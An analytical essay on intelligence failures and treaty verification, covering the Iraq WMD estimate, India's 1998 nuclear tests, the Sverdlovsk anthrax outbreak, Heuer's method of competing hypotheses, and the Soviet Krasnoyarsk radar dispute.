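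The rush probably did less harm than it seems. The second-ranking official responsible for such estimates told the senators that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus", and the WMD Commission also concluded that more time would not have changed the main judgments. Three more months of meetings among people with the same reports and assumptions would mostly have improved the wording. The agencies needed the time to get the Italian rocket's specifications, read the Niger documents and insist on an interview with Curveball. They had already had more than a year to start on the specifications and the interview.

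In the chemical weapons judgment, analysts built one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called "layering". They treated a certain type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical weapons. They inferred from sightings of the trucks that Iraq was moving such weapons, then that it was making new ones, and then that it had a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year. If each of three such inferences has a 70 percent chance of being right when the one before it is right, the last has only a 34 percent chance of being right on this evidence. Readers of the estimate saw only the final conclusion, without the doubts about the earlier inferences.

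Two other errors made the stockpile look more certain. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who did not know this saw more activity in the images and thought that Iraq was doing more. A senior chemical weapons analyst also told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme, until Curveball's reports of biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. Curveball's inventions thus supported two of the estimate's conclusions, which would have seemed to a reader to reinforce each other.

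### The inspections and the search after the war

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with stronger powers. According to the National Security Archive, the new arrangements followed long negotiations in the Security Council and a clear American and British threat of force. A new UN commission, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear questions.

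The inspections were the best source of independent evidence since 1998, because inspectors could go to the places analysts had been judging from a distance. At the Amiriyah vaccine institute, which the October estimate had listed as a biological weapons plant, they found no sign of weapons work. The IAEA investigated the tubes and found that everything it saw in Iraq fitted the rocket explanation. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, many American analysts dismissed such findings as the result of Iraqi deception and the inspectors' inexperience.

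On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, was more guarded, saying that Iraq was cooperating more but had still not accounted for all the weapons it had once possessed. UNMOVIC had also confirmed one violation, a missile that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and was supervising its destruction. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) suggests that the two bodies may have differed because their leaders read Iraq's obligations more or less strictly, or because Iraq had been more open about its nuclear past. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, after sixteen weeks, and the invasion began two days later.

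After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its officials and scientists. It published its main conclusions on 30 September 2004.

| | Estimate of October 2002 | Main evidence | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Programme under way again; a weapon probably within the decade | Aluminium tubes | No attempt to restart after 1991; tubes best explained by rockets |
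| Biological | Iraq has weapons and mobile plants | Curveball | Stocks destroyed in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq has weapons, probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | Satellite images of trucks | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Missiles | Ranges beyond the UN limit | Several kinds of reporting | Correct |

The agencies had expressed "high confidence" in the biological and chemical judgments and "moderate confidence" in the nuclear one.

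### What the inquiries found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. It blamed "group think", and found signs of it from well before the analysts began writing. The agencies had told their collectors to find out where Iraq's weapons were and how many it was making, but not whether it had any. Collectors and analysts tended to assume that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ill-informed. The committee assessed the accuracy of the judgments only later, in *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), which compared them with what investigators found in Iraq.

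The WMD Commission (2005) told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments. It said that analysts had begun with a reasonable suspicion, come to presume it was true, and in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable informant could have changed their minds. The commission also found that the CIA was slow to admit its mistakes. Two analysts who pressed for a reassessment after the war had to leave their unit. Neither American inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though the commission thought that the expectation of war had made them more willing to accept doubtful evidence.

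Lord Butler chaired the committee of British Privy Counsellors that wrote the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). The committee compared the government's assessments with a list of all the underlying intelligence, including reports that the agencies had rejected. It found no deliberate distortion. But when the Secret Intelligence Service rechecked its informants after the war, many turned out to be doubtful. The committee also criticised the government's public dossier of September 2002 for pushing its judgments to the outer limits of the intelligence and leaving out warnings about how thin that intelligence was.

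### Jervis's defence of the analysts

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that the inquiries had reasoned backwards, from a bad result to bad methods. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *Why Intelligence Fails*, a summary of Jervis's book of that name, pairs the Iraq case with the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran. Jervis agreed that the agencies had been wrong and far too confident, but held that their central inference was reasonable:

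- Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors, even though this prolonged ruinous sanctions. The simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide.
- The true explanation was stranger. Saddam had given up the weapons but kept up the obstruction, partly to look strong at home and abroad. Hardly anyone argued for this at the time.
- Reading an ambiguous report in the light of what one already knows is not a mistake. Scientists do it, and Bayes' rule requires it.
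- Better methods would therefore have made the analysts less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

The WMD Commission had already considered a similar defence and agreed with it "only in part". It blamed the analysts for accepting weak evidence as confirmation when they could have found its weaknesses. The tubes are the clearest example, since Energy Department analysts had the same samples and got the answer right. The Commission did not blame those who got it wrong for suspecting Iraq, and even doubted that a closer study of Saddam's political position would have changed their minds.

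Bayes' rule allows analysts to start with a strong prior belief, but they can count it only once. If they believe Curveball largely because his story fits what they already think, his story shouldn't then make them much more certain. Yet his reports were the main reason analysts moved from judging, in earlier estimates, that Iraq *could* have biological weapons to judging that it *had* them.

Defenders of the analysts also point out that intelligence services in other countries, including some that opposed the war, believed much the same thing. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services had shared reports without always identifying the sources. A service could receive its own informant's story from an ally and mistake it for confirmation.

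*Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that honest mistakes by the agencies can't explain the invasion, since neither Bush nor the national security adviser had read the whole estimate and the public campaign for war began before it existed. If so, better corroboration might have changed the estimate without stopping the war.

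Jervis makes a good case that suspicion was reasonable in October 2002. His defence of the analysts is much weaker for March 2003, by which time inspectors had visited the suspected sites and the analysts had barely changed their views. He also treats the loss of certainty as a fairly small matter. That may be fair for a historian asking whether the analysts were sensible, but a government's decision to accuse or invade another state can depend on the difference between "probably has" and "has".

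### How much more time the inspectors needed

On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that the main remaining disarmament tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. That estimate was probably about right for checking the specific claims in the American case. The IAEA had nearly finished checking the nuclear claims. Inspectors could also have compared Curveball's account with the site he described and looked for the people he named. When American investigators reached those people later that year, all of them denied knowing of the project he had alleged. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), which compared the intelligence assessments with the inspectors' findings, concluded that the inspections had worked better than most people realised before the war.

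It is less clear that months of searching could have proved that Iraq had no hidden stocks. Suppose officials were 90 percent sure in November 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons, and that each month of inspections had an even chance of finding any that existed. Four months without a find should have lowered their confidence to 36 percent, and eight months to about 3 percent. But suppose they also thought there was a one-in-five chance that any such weapons were hidden too well for inspectors ever to find. Four months without a find would then lower their confidence only to 69 percent, and no amount of further fruitless searching could lower it below 64 percent. Much of the disagreement over giving the inspectors more time can be read as a disagreement about how likely it was that any weapons were hidden too well to find.

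To reduce it, inspectors would have needed evidence of what had happened to the old weapons, such as records of the destruction in 1991, remains at the sites, and frank interviews with the people who did the work. Iraqis had little reason to speak frankly while Saddam was in power. Even with the country under occupation and many senior officials in custody, the Iraq Survey Group did not publish its main conclusions until eighteen months after the invasion. A full accounting under Saddam would probably have taken longer and might never have been finished. Iraq could also have had no weapons left and still been in breach of its duty to account for them, so inspectors might have removed the main reason for war without being able to declare Iraq compliant.

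Waiting had drawbacks, because Iraq had let the inspectors in under threat of attack, and the United States and Britain could not keep an invasion force in the Gulf indefinitely. Koch and colleagues add that several members of the Security Council had long wanted to return to normal, profitable relations with Iraq. But on the nuclear question, which most alarmed the American public, the agencies had estimated in October that Iraq would not have a weapon before 2007 to 2009. By that estimate, the response window was still almost four years long, and Blix was asking for a few months of it.

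## Allowing for denial and deception

Deception by India fooled American analysts, and five years later, in Iraq, they saw deception behind evidence that was accurate. Analysts dealing with a party that may be hiding activity or planting false signs have to guard against both mistakes, but most of their methods mainly protect against being fooled.

### India's tests of May 1998

In December 1995, American analysts saw in satellite images that India was preparing an underground nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. They gave warning in time, as Clark (2021) recounts in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*. American diplomats protested, and many observers credit them with stopping the test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. The New York Times later reported that the United States may have helped India hide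 its next attempt, because confronting Indian officials had shown them what American satellites could see.

India set off three devices at Pokhran on 11 May 1998 and announced two more tests on 13 May. According to the National Security Archive, it had concealed its preparations far better this time, and The Independent reported that it seemed to have timed the work for gaps in American satellite coverage. Recent pictures had shown nothing unusual at the site, so none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert when the first clear signs appeared late on Sunday 10 May, Washington time, as Diamond (1998) reported in *India able to evade satellites*. The first tests took place a few hours later.

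Concealment explains only part of this. India's new governing party had openly promised to make the country a nuclear power, but officials in Washington assumed that it would weigh the consequences as they would. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, blamed both that assumption and the collection of intelligence. India's first test, in May 1974, had also come as a surprise. In early 1972, the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned that India could prepare a test unseen because the United States was giving the subject only modest priority. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, reporting on India then fell off during the 20 months before the test.

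In May 1998, satellites missed India's preparations for nuclear tests, but a test ban does not prohibit preparations. A Senate aide asked in the Washington Times' *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998) how satellites that had missed three tests could verify a test ban. Seismic stations around the world recorded the explosion of 11 May within minutes, though they did not pick up the much smaller tests that India announced two days later. India had not signed the test ban treaty, so there was no violation to find. The lesson for verification applies to activities that leave no signal as plain as an explosion.

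### Collecting against a party that knows the schedule

A state that knows when a satellite will pass can stop work and cover up beforehand. Suppose it has to do four hours of visible work a day for 30 days. One picture a day, taken at a known hour, may never show the work. One picture a day at a random hour, from a satellite that can take pictures in the dark, has a one-in-six chance of showing the work each day and a better than 99 percent chance of showing it at least once over the month. Unpredictable timing matters far more here than sharper pictures.

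That figure applies if analysts study every picture. If they look closely at only one in ten, the chance of catching the work falls to about 40 percent. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Diamond after the Indian tests that analysts "don't always look at every picture that's taken".

Satellites must burn fuel to change orbit, so governments mostly make observation unpredictable by using many satellites. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that commercial satellites now provide detailed images every day, and that thermal sensors can detect heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant. Software helps sort the images, though deliberate disguise still makes fully automatic detection difficult. They expect AI to help with concealment as well as detection. Commercial demand steadily improves concealment tools, whereas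 governments have tended to improve detection in bursts, after a crisis exposes a gap.

Analysts can also use sources that follow no timetable, such as intercepted messages, informants and instruments that record continuously. An informant inside a programme can report activity that the suspect state hides when a satellite passes. But the state can feed informants false stories, so their reports need different checks.

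### Motive, opportunity, means and the vetting of sources

The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* describes a checklist by Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. The checklist first covers whether the other party has a motive to deceive, an opportunity to do so through channels that reach the analyst, and the means to succeed. It then covers the party's past practice, how easily the party could manipulate each source, and the quality of the evidence.

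Showing that a state has the motive, opportunity and means to hide a violation is usually weak evidence that it has committed one. Nearly every accused state would want to hide a violation, controls its own territory and has a security service. Many compliant states also have something to hide, such as conventional weapons, commercial secrets or an embarrassing accident. If 95 percent of violators and 80 percent of compliant states had all three, finding all three would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

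The question about sources is more useful because it helps analysts decide which evidence to discount. A state can stage a scene for a camera or coach a witness on its own soil, but it has much more trouble altering a seismic record made in another country. An analyst who suspects deception should therefore discount the witness's account and keep full confidence in the foreign record, rather than discount all the evidence a little.

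Many Western intelligence services grade a human source and the source's report separately, with a letter for reliability and a number for credibility, so that a believable story doesn't make an untested informant look reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, lists the usual reasons informants invent things: they lose their access to secrets, fear being dropped, want more money, or are secretly working for the other side. Case officers detect fabrication mainly by testing a source over time, and a new source has no record to check.

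Mulligan, a former CIA officer, expects AI to make this vetting harder. A language model can turn names, organisation charts and a source's earlier reports into a steady supply of plausible intelligence. Convincing photographs and documents used to require the help of an intelligence service, but now anyone can make them. Mulligan also cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent, if one source in twenty were lying, more than a quarter of the sources it flagged would be honest.

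### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Reports reached the Western press that autumn, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked whether the cause was an accident at a biological weapons site. The Soviet Union, which had joined the ban on such weapons, replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and it refused further consultations.

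It was a good cover story. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and bad meat does cause outbreaks. The Soviet government also admitted that there had been an epidemic, which was all that outsiders could already establish. It held the evidence that could refute the story, and the KGB had collected the hospital records.

In April 1988, Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented the meat explanation in detail to American scientists. The American government did not accept it, but some independent experts thought it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the CIA on the outbreak. In May 1992, President Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief in 1979, told a Russian newspaper that the military was responsible.

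Meselson led a team to the city the next month. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes out of the KGB's reach, and in 1993 they published findings from 42 autopsies showing that the victims had inhaled anthrax. In 1994 Meselson's team published a map of the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind on 2 April 1979. Animals had died further along the same line.

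### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method for weighing several explanations at once. Analysts list every reasonable hypothesis, including deception, across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They score how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and remove items that do not help distinguish between the hypotheses. They then add up only the negative scores and rank the hypothesis with the fewest points against it as the most likely. Finally, they check how much the result depends on a few doubtful scores and list future observations that would change it.

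Counting only the negatives has some appeal where deception is possible, because a deceiver can more easily produce evidence that fits a false story than remove everything that contradicts it. The table below applies the method to Sverdlovsk, with illustrative scores.

| Evidence | Tainted meat | Military release and cover-up |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet officials blame meat | +2 | +1 |
| Anthrax is common in local livestock | +1 | 0 |
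| New cases appear for about six weeks | +1 | −1 |
| Moscow refuses consultations | −1 | +1 |
| Emigrants describe lung disease | −1 | +1 |
| **Points against, by 1988** | **−2** | **−1** |
| Autopsies show inhaled anthrax (1993) | −2 | +2 |
| Victims were downwind of the site (1994) | −2 | +2 |
| **Points against, by 1994** | **−6** | **−1** |

The official story rightly has no effect on the totals, because Moscow would have told it either way. By 1988 a military release is ahead by one point, which comes from emigrants' hearsay. An analyst who distrusted the emigrants would score that cell 0 and get a tie, and opinion outside the government was also roughly evenly divided. The point against a release was a mistake. Experts had expected people to fall ill within days of inhaling anthrax, but the later research found that it could take as long as six weeks.

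The table also shows the method's flaws. Anthrax in local livestock made a natural outbreak more likely from the start, but the scoring doesn't include this. The 42 autopsies all but ruled out meat as the cause, yet they count for only twice as much as the emigrants' hearsay. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives a starker example, in which a hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one weak point against it. The paper also objects that the method never defines "consistent", so one analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence.

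### Whether the method improves judgment

American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques since 2004, and this one is among the best known. The evidence for it was thin then and has since weakened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that the technique had shown significant advantages over informal analysis in an experiment by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) described the same results as mixed, because the technique had helped analysts with one problem but not another.

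Cheikes and colleagues tested the method with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Everyone received 60 pieces of evidence, in four rounds, about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship *Iowa*, and 12 people were randomly assigned to use the method. The test measured whether people gave more weight to new evidence when it supported what they already believed. Among people without analytic experience, the method greatly reduced this tendency. The correlation between their beliefs and their later ratings of evidence was 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without it. The method made no significant difference among the experienced analysts, for whom it was designed. It also did not significantly reduce participants' attachment to their first hypothesis. With so few people in each group, neither result is very reliable.

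The best test on working analysts involved 50 from a British intelligence organisation. A random half were taught the method in a half-day session, and the rest worked as they liked. All 50 had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Bayes' rule gave the correct probabilities, with the most likely tribe at 46 percent. The results appear in the paper by Mandel and colleagues and in Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

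| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Match between ratings of evidence and its true usefulness (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. The method made analysts much better at recognising which facts mattered, but this did not lead to better answers, and far fewer of them used the base rates. For comparison, random guesses would have had an average error of 0.33. Most of the trained analysts also broke the method's central rule, which is to rely on the negative scores alone. Only five of the 25 followed it, while 19 counted evidence on both sides, as Bayes' rule requires.

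The tribe problem gave analysts exact figures from a perfectly reliable source, which critics could call unlike real intelligence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore used vague words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. In six cases, 227 Canadian graduates recruited online judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The method gave no advantage on any test of consistent reasoning. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users counted two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence, and pointing out the overlap made the error worse. The same error made Curveball's hundred reports look so strong.

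None of these experiments quite tests the method against deception. In the tribe experiment, the captive had taken a truth serum so that analysts would not worry about lies. The *Iowa* evidence contained conflicting experts but no planned deception. Writing down a deception hypothesis may still stop a team from forgetting it, and nobody has shown otherwise. But the experiments do give good reason not to use the scores as probabilities or treat a completed table as grounds for a finding.

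Two simpler steps helped more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 1, then averaged them across analysts, which together cut the error by 61 percent. Much of that gain came from averaging out random scatter, and groups of only two or three were enough to get most of it. The makeup of the group also matters. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias in people who worked alone or in groups with mixed views than in like-minded groups. All the groups used a version of Heuer's method, so it evidently did not protect the like-minded ones from bias.

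### When missing evidence counts against a suspect

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns against rejecting deception merely because there is no sign of it, since good deception leaves few signs. This advice is sound, but analysts who follow it may be tempted to count a search that finds nothing as a sign of guilt, because they should expect that result if a state is skilled at hiding.

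Counting an empty search as evidence of a violation is a mistake in likelihood-ratio terms. A search for a secret plant in a compliant state will almost always find nothing, so finding nothing cannot be much more probable if there is a violation. An empty search therefore lowers suspicion if it could have found a violation, and leaves suspicion unchanged if the other side could hide everything. The possibility of concealment is a valid reason only to give an empty search little weight.

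People may find this hard to accept because one part of the suspicion does grow. Suppose analysts think there is a 15 percent chance of a violation in the open and a 15 percent chance of a hidden one. They then run a search that would certainly find the first but could not find the second.

| | Before the search | After it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 70% | 82% |
| Violation in the open | 15% | 0% |
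| Hidden violation | 15% | 18% |

A hidden violation has become more likely, but the total chance of a violation has fallen from 30 to 18 percent. An analyst who looks only at the bottom row will think the suspicion is growing stronger.

Missing evidence can count against a suspect when an innocent party would have left something to find. An ordinary outbreak of food poisoning leaves hospital records. If a government covering up a weapons accident would remove them nine times in ten, and a secretive government that had no accident would remove them three times in ten, their absence has a likelihood ratio of 3. That ratio depends on the second figure, so analysts need to know how the state behaves when it has nothing to hide. They badly misjudged this in Iraq, where Saddam obstructed inspectors even though he had no weapons left to protect.

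The number of separate systems that a deceiver has to defeat also matters. A state with an even chance of hiding from each of three independent systems has only a one-in-eight chance of hiding from all of them. If all three detect nothing, a 30 percent suspicion should fall to about 5 percent. If one trick or leak could defeat all three at once, it should fall only to about 18 percent. It is often reasonable to say that a state could have fooled a satellite, but the claim that it fooled every system is much stronger, and analysts should start it at a correspondingly lower probability.

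A suspicion becomes impossible to refute if, after each empty search, analysts raise their estimate of the other side's skill at concealment just enough to keep the suspicion as strong as before. Some experimental evidence suggests that people reason this way. Cheikes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which pairs of US Army analysts predicted where an enemy would attack. The analysts received equal amounts of evidence for the two most likely routes, yet tended to become more confident in their first choice. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception.

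The CIA did the same with a real person, Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. Counterintelligence officers who believed he was a plant confined him for more than three years. They treated the gaps in his story as lies, and when other Soviet sources vouched for him, they concluded that those sources were plants too. The agency cleared him in 1968. Heuer, who later reviewed the case, thought it had been reasonable to consider a plot. He came to believe Nosenko partly because a plot would have required Moscow to give away a great many true secrets to support one false defector.

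A deception has to use up money, people or real secrets, so analysts can make the deception hypothesis testable again by looking for those losses. Before a search, they can also write down which results would lower their suspicion, and by how much. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, advises keeping the deception hypothesis until analysts can reject it "with good cause". A government that follows this advice has to decide early what would count as good cause.

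### How much time deception adds

The analysis takes little time. The British analysts learned Heuer's method in half a day and applied it in a morning or an afternoon. Vetting a new source can take months, because it requires comparing the source's reports with later events.

The long delays come from waiting for evidence that the suspect does not control. At Sverdlovsk, the United States raised its suspicion within a year of the outbreak, and the autopsy findings and victims' addresses that later settled the matter already existed. Outside scientists had to wait thirteen years for a government that would let them in, and then collected most of the evidence they used in a few weeks over two visits.

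## Testing the evidence against the treaty text: the Krasnoyarsk radar

Once analysts have established what a state has done, its accusers still have to show that an agreement forbids it. This can take years even when the facts are clear. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Nobody disputed where it stood or which way it faced, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, banned some radars in that position and allowed others, depending on their purpose. The Soviet Union did not publicly admit that the radar violated the treaty until October 1989.

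| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1979 | Soviet government approves the radar; construction begins some time later |
| July 1983 | American satellite detects it |
| January 1984 | First US compliance report: "almost certainly" a violation |
| February 1985 | Second report: a violation, without qualification |
| December 1986 | Soviet official concedes the violation in an internal note |
| September 1987 | Members of the US Congress visit the site |
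| October 1987 | Soviet Union halts construction |
| July–August 1988 | Moscow offers to dismantle the radar on conditions; Reagan decides not to declare a "material breach" for now |
| September 1989 | Soviet foreign minister promises to dismantle it |
| 23 October 1989 | He admits the violation to the Soviet parliament |

### What the treaty allowed

The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory against missiles or laying the groundwork for such a defence. A nationwide defence needs large radars to guide its interceptors, and the radars take years to build. A ban on putting them in the interior would therefore give each side years of warning that the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

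Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack. Article VI(b), as reprinted by Russian Life (2012), allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar there can detect incoming missiles, but according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, it does not contribute to an effective defence of the interior.

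The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty set a further rule for large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically from a flat face of fixed antennas. The rule applies to any such radar whose average power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, exceeds three million. The Krasnoyarsk radar belonged to a type with a transmitting antenna of about 30 by 40 metres. A radar of that size reaches the limit at an average power of only 2.5 kilowatts, so analysts could be confident from its dimensions alone that the rule applied.

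In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions for American delegates to a 1988 treaty review, the government listed the five permitted uses of such large radars:

- guiding interceptors in one of the few areas where the treaty allowed missile defences
- testing at an agreed test range
- early warning, from the border and facing outward
- tracking objects in outer space
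- monitoring compliance with agreements, as part of national technical means.

The radar's location ruled out the first three. The last two had no geographical limit, probably because a country may need to track satellites and foreign missile tests from many places. Whether the radar fit either one depended on its purpose, which satellite photographs cannot show.

Early-warning and space-tracking radars look alike from above because warheads and satellites are both small, fast objects in space, and a radar that can track one can often track the other. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the Soviet Union developed its first early-warning radars from space-surveillance models, and planned from 1972 to use its early-warning network for space surveillance too. An analyst can measure the direction and tilt of an unfinished radar's face,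 but can't observe its signals until someone switches it on.

### Why nobody saw it sooner

Podvig dates the Soviet government's approval of the radar to September 1979. The start of construction is less certain. In March 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that construction had been under way for several years when the satellite found the radar, which would put the start in about 1980 or 1981.

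The newspaper blamed the late sighting on cloud and the long Arctic night, but these can explain only part of the delay. The site is at about 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle, and has more than six hours of daylight even in midwinter. Bad weather could hide a building site for months, but several summers passed before the sighting. Analysts expected early-warning radars to be on the border, so they may have searched the interior less carefully.

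### The Soviet explanation

The treaty's joint commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, met in private. After the discovery, the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar was illegal and asked for a halt to construction. Starodubov called the charge "groundless". According to *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), which drew on a leaked secret report, Starodubov said the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft, and help check that both sides were meeting their obligations in space. The treaty allowed a radar at that location only for these two uses.

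American analysts compared this explanation with what they could see:

- The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. In that position, it would fill the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network.
- It resembled other radars that Soviet officials had themselves described as early-warning radars.
- Its face was tilted for watching the horizon, where missiles first appear, rather than for following satellites overhead.
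- It could not observe Soviet manned spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed. It might track some satellites in medium or high orbits, but only occasionally, and other Soviet radars could do this better.

The radar's direction and the gap it would fill count as one piece of evidence, since a radar has to face the gap it fills. But the tilt, the design and the poor view of spacecraft each made the Soviet explanation less likely, and together they left little doubt that the radar's main purpose was early warning.

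The Soviet explanation was still partly true. Podvig thinks the radar would certainly have tracked satellites, but that it counted as an early-warning radar because it was the same type as those at Pechora and Gabala. The treaty had no explicit rule for a radar with two purposes. The American reading makes more sense, because if some use for space tracking exempted a radar, almost any early-warning radar would be exempt and Article VI(b) would prohibit almost nothing. The negotiators could have prevented much of the argument by requiring advance notice of any large space-tracking radar, or by limiting the direction and tilt of its face.

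The second American compliance report, in February 1985, dropped the "almost certainly" of the first. Yet the secret 1984 report that Gertz described already contained most of the technical arguments that American delegates were told to use in 1988. The public record contains no new observation to explain the firmer wording, though the government may have had secret evidence.

### A second charge that was harder to prove

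Some American officials also suspected that the radar was meant for "battle management", or guiding interceptors towards incoming warheads. This would have been a much more serious violation, because it would have suggested that Moscow was preparing a nationwide defence. But the radar was illegal even if its only purpose was early warning. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that many critics of Reagan's arms control policy agreed that the radar broke the treaty, while the administration was still debating the radar's military use.

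The main argument that the radar was meant for battle management was its location. Twenty senators pointed out in June 1988 that it stood near important missile bases, and that building it inland had given up at least six minutes of warning. They implied that a country interested only in early warning would have built it on the border.

Cost explains the choice of site about as well. Building at a legal site such as Noril'sk, in the far north, would have meant brutal weather and no infrastructure. In *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the arms control specialist Michael Krepon quotes two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who wrote that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff made the decision. The CIA's director, William Webster, had suggested much the same reason in 1988, describing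 the land nearer the border as wasteland. The lost minutes may not have mattered much to Soviet planners. Podvig notes that the only American missiles able to exploit the north-eastern gap were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuited to a disarming first strike.

The United States also weakened its own claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was built for battle management. In 1988 it instructed its delegates to argue that physical features seen by satellite could give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for early warning or missile defence. This was a sensible reply to a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their features, but the argument applied equally to Krasnoyarsk.

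### Why the joint commission could not settle it

By July 1988 the United States had raised the radar at eight successive meetings of the Standing Consultative Commission. The commission could work when both sides wanted a clearer rule, as in 1978, when they agreed on what it meant to test a radar "in an ABM mode". At Krasnoyarsk, the main obstacle was a false statement about the radar's purpose, and the commission had no power to inspect the site.

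The Reagan administration also had little faith in the commission. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the commission's role shrank during Reagan's first term, as public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle told the Los Angeles Times that the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and that "the problem is violations". By August 1988, American delegates to the treaty review had orders to avoid technical discussions and ask only how Moscow would correct its violations.

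The commission's secrecy left other governments poorly informed. A British minister said in March 1986 that the radar's position raised "serious questions", but did not call it a violation, according to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament. That December, another minister told Parliament that the commission's proceedings were confidential and that Washington had not received a satisfactory answer. Britain had reason to be cautious because Moscow was also complaining about an American-designed radar in Yorkshire.

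In September 1987, the Soviet Union let a small group of US members of Congress visit Krasnoyarsk. The visitors could confirm that the radar was unfinished, but an unfinishedradar has no signals to measure. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times editorial published that month, called the radar a clear violation but said that nobody in the United States knew why Moscow had built it. It added that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same job legally.

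A visit to another suspected site also failed to settle a dispute. The United States objected to two radars that the Soviet Union had moved from a missile defence test range to an electronics plant near Gomel. American officials visited the plant in December 1987 and did not change their finding. The Soviet side could say that the equipment was not operating, but the American side could reply that it did not have to be operating to violate the treaty.

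### What Moscow knew

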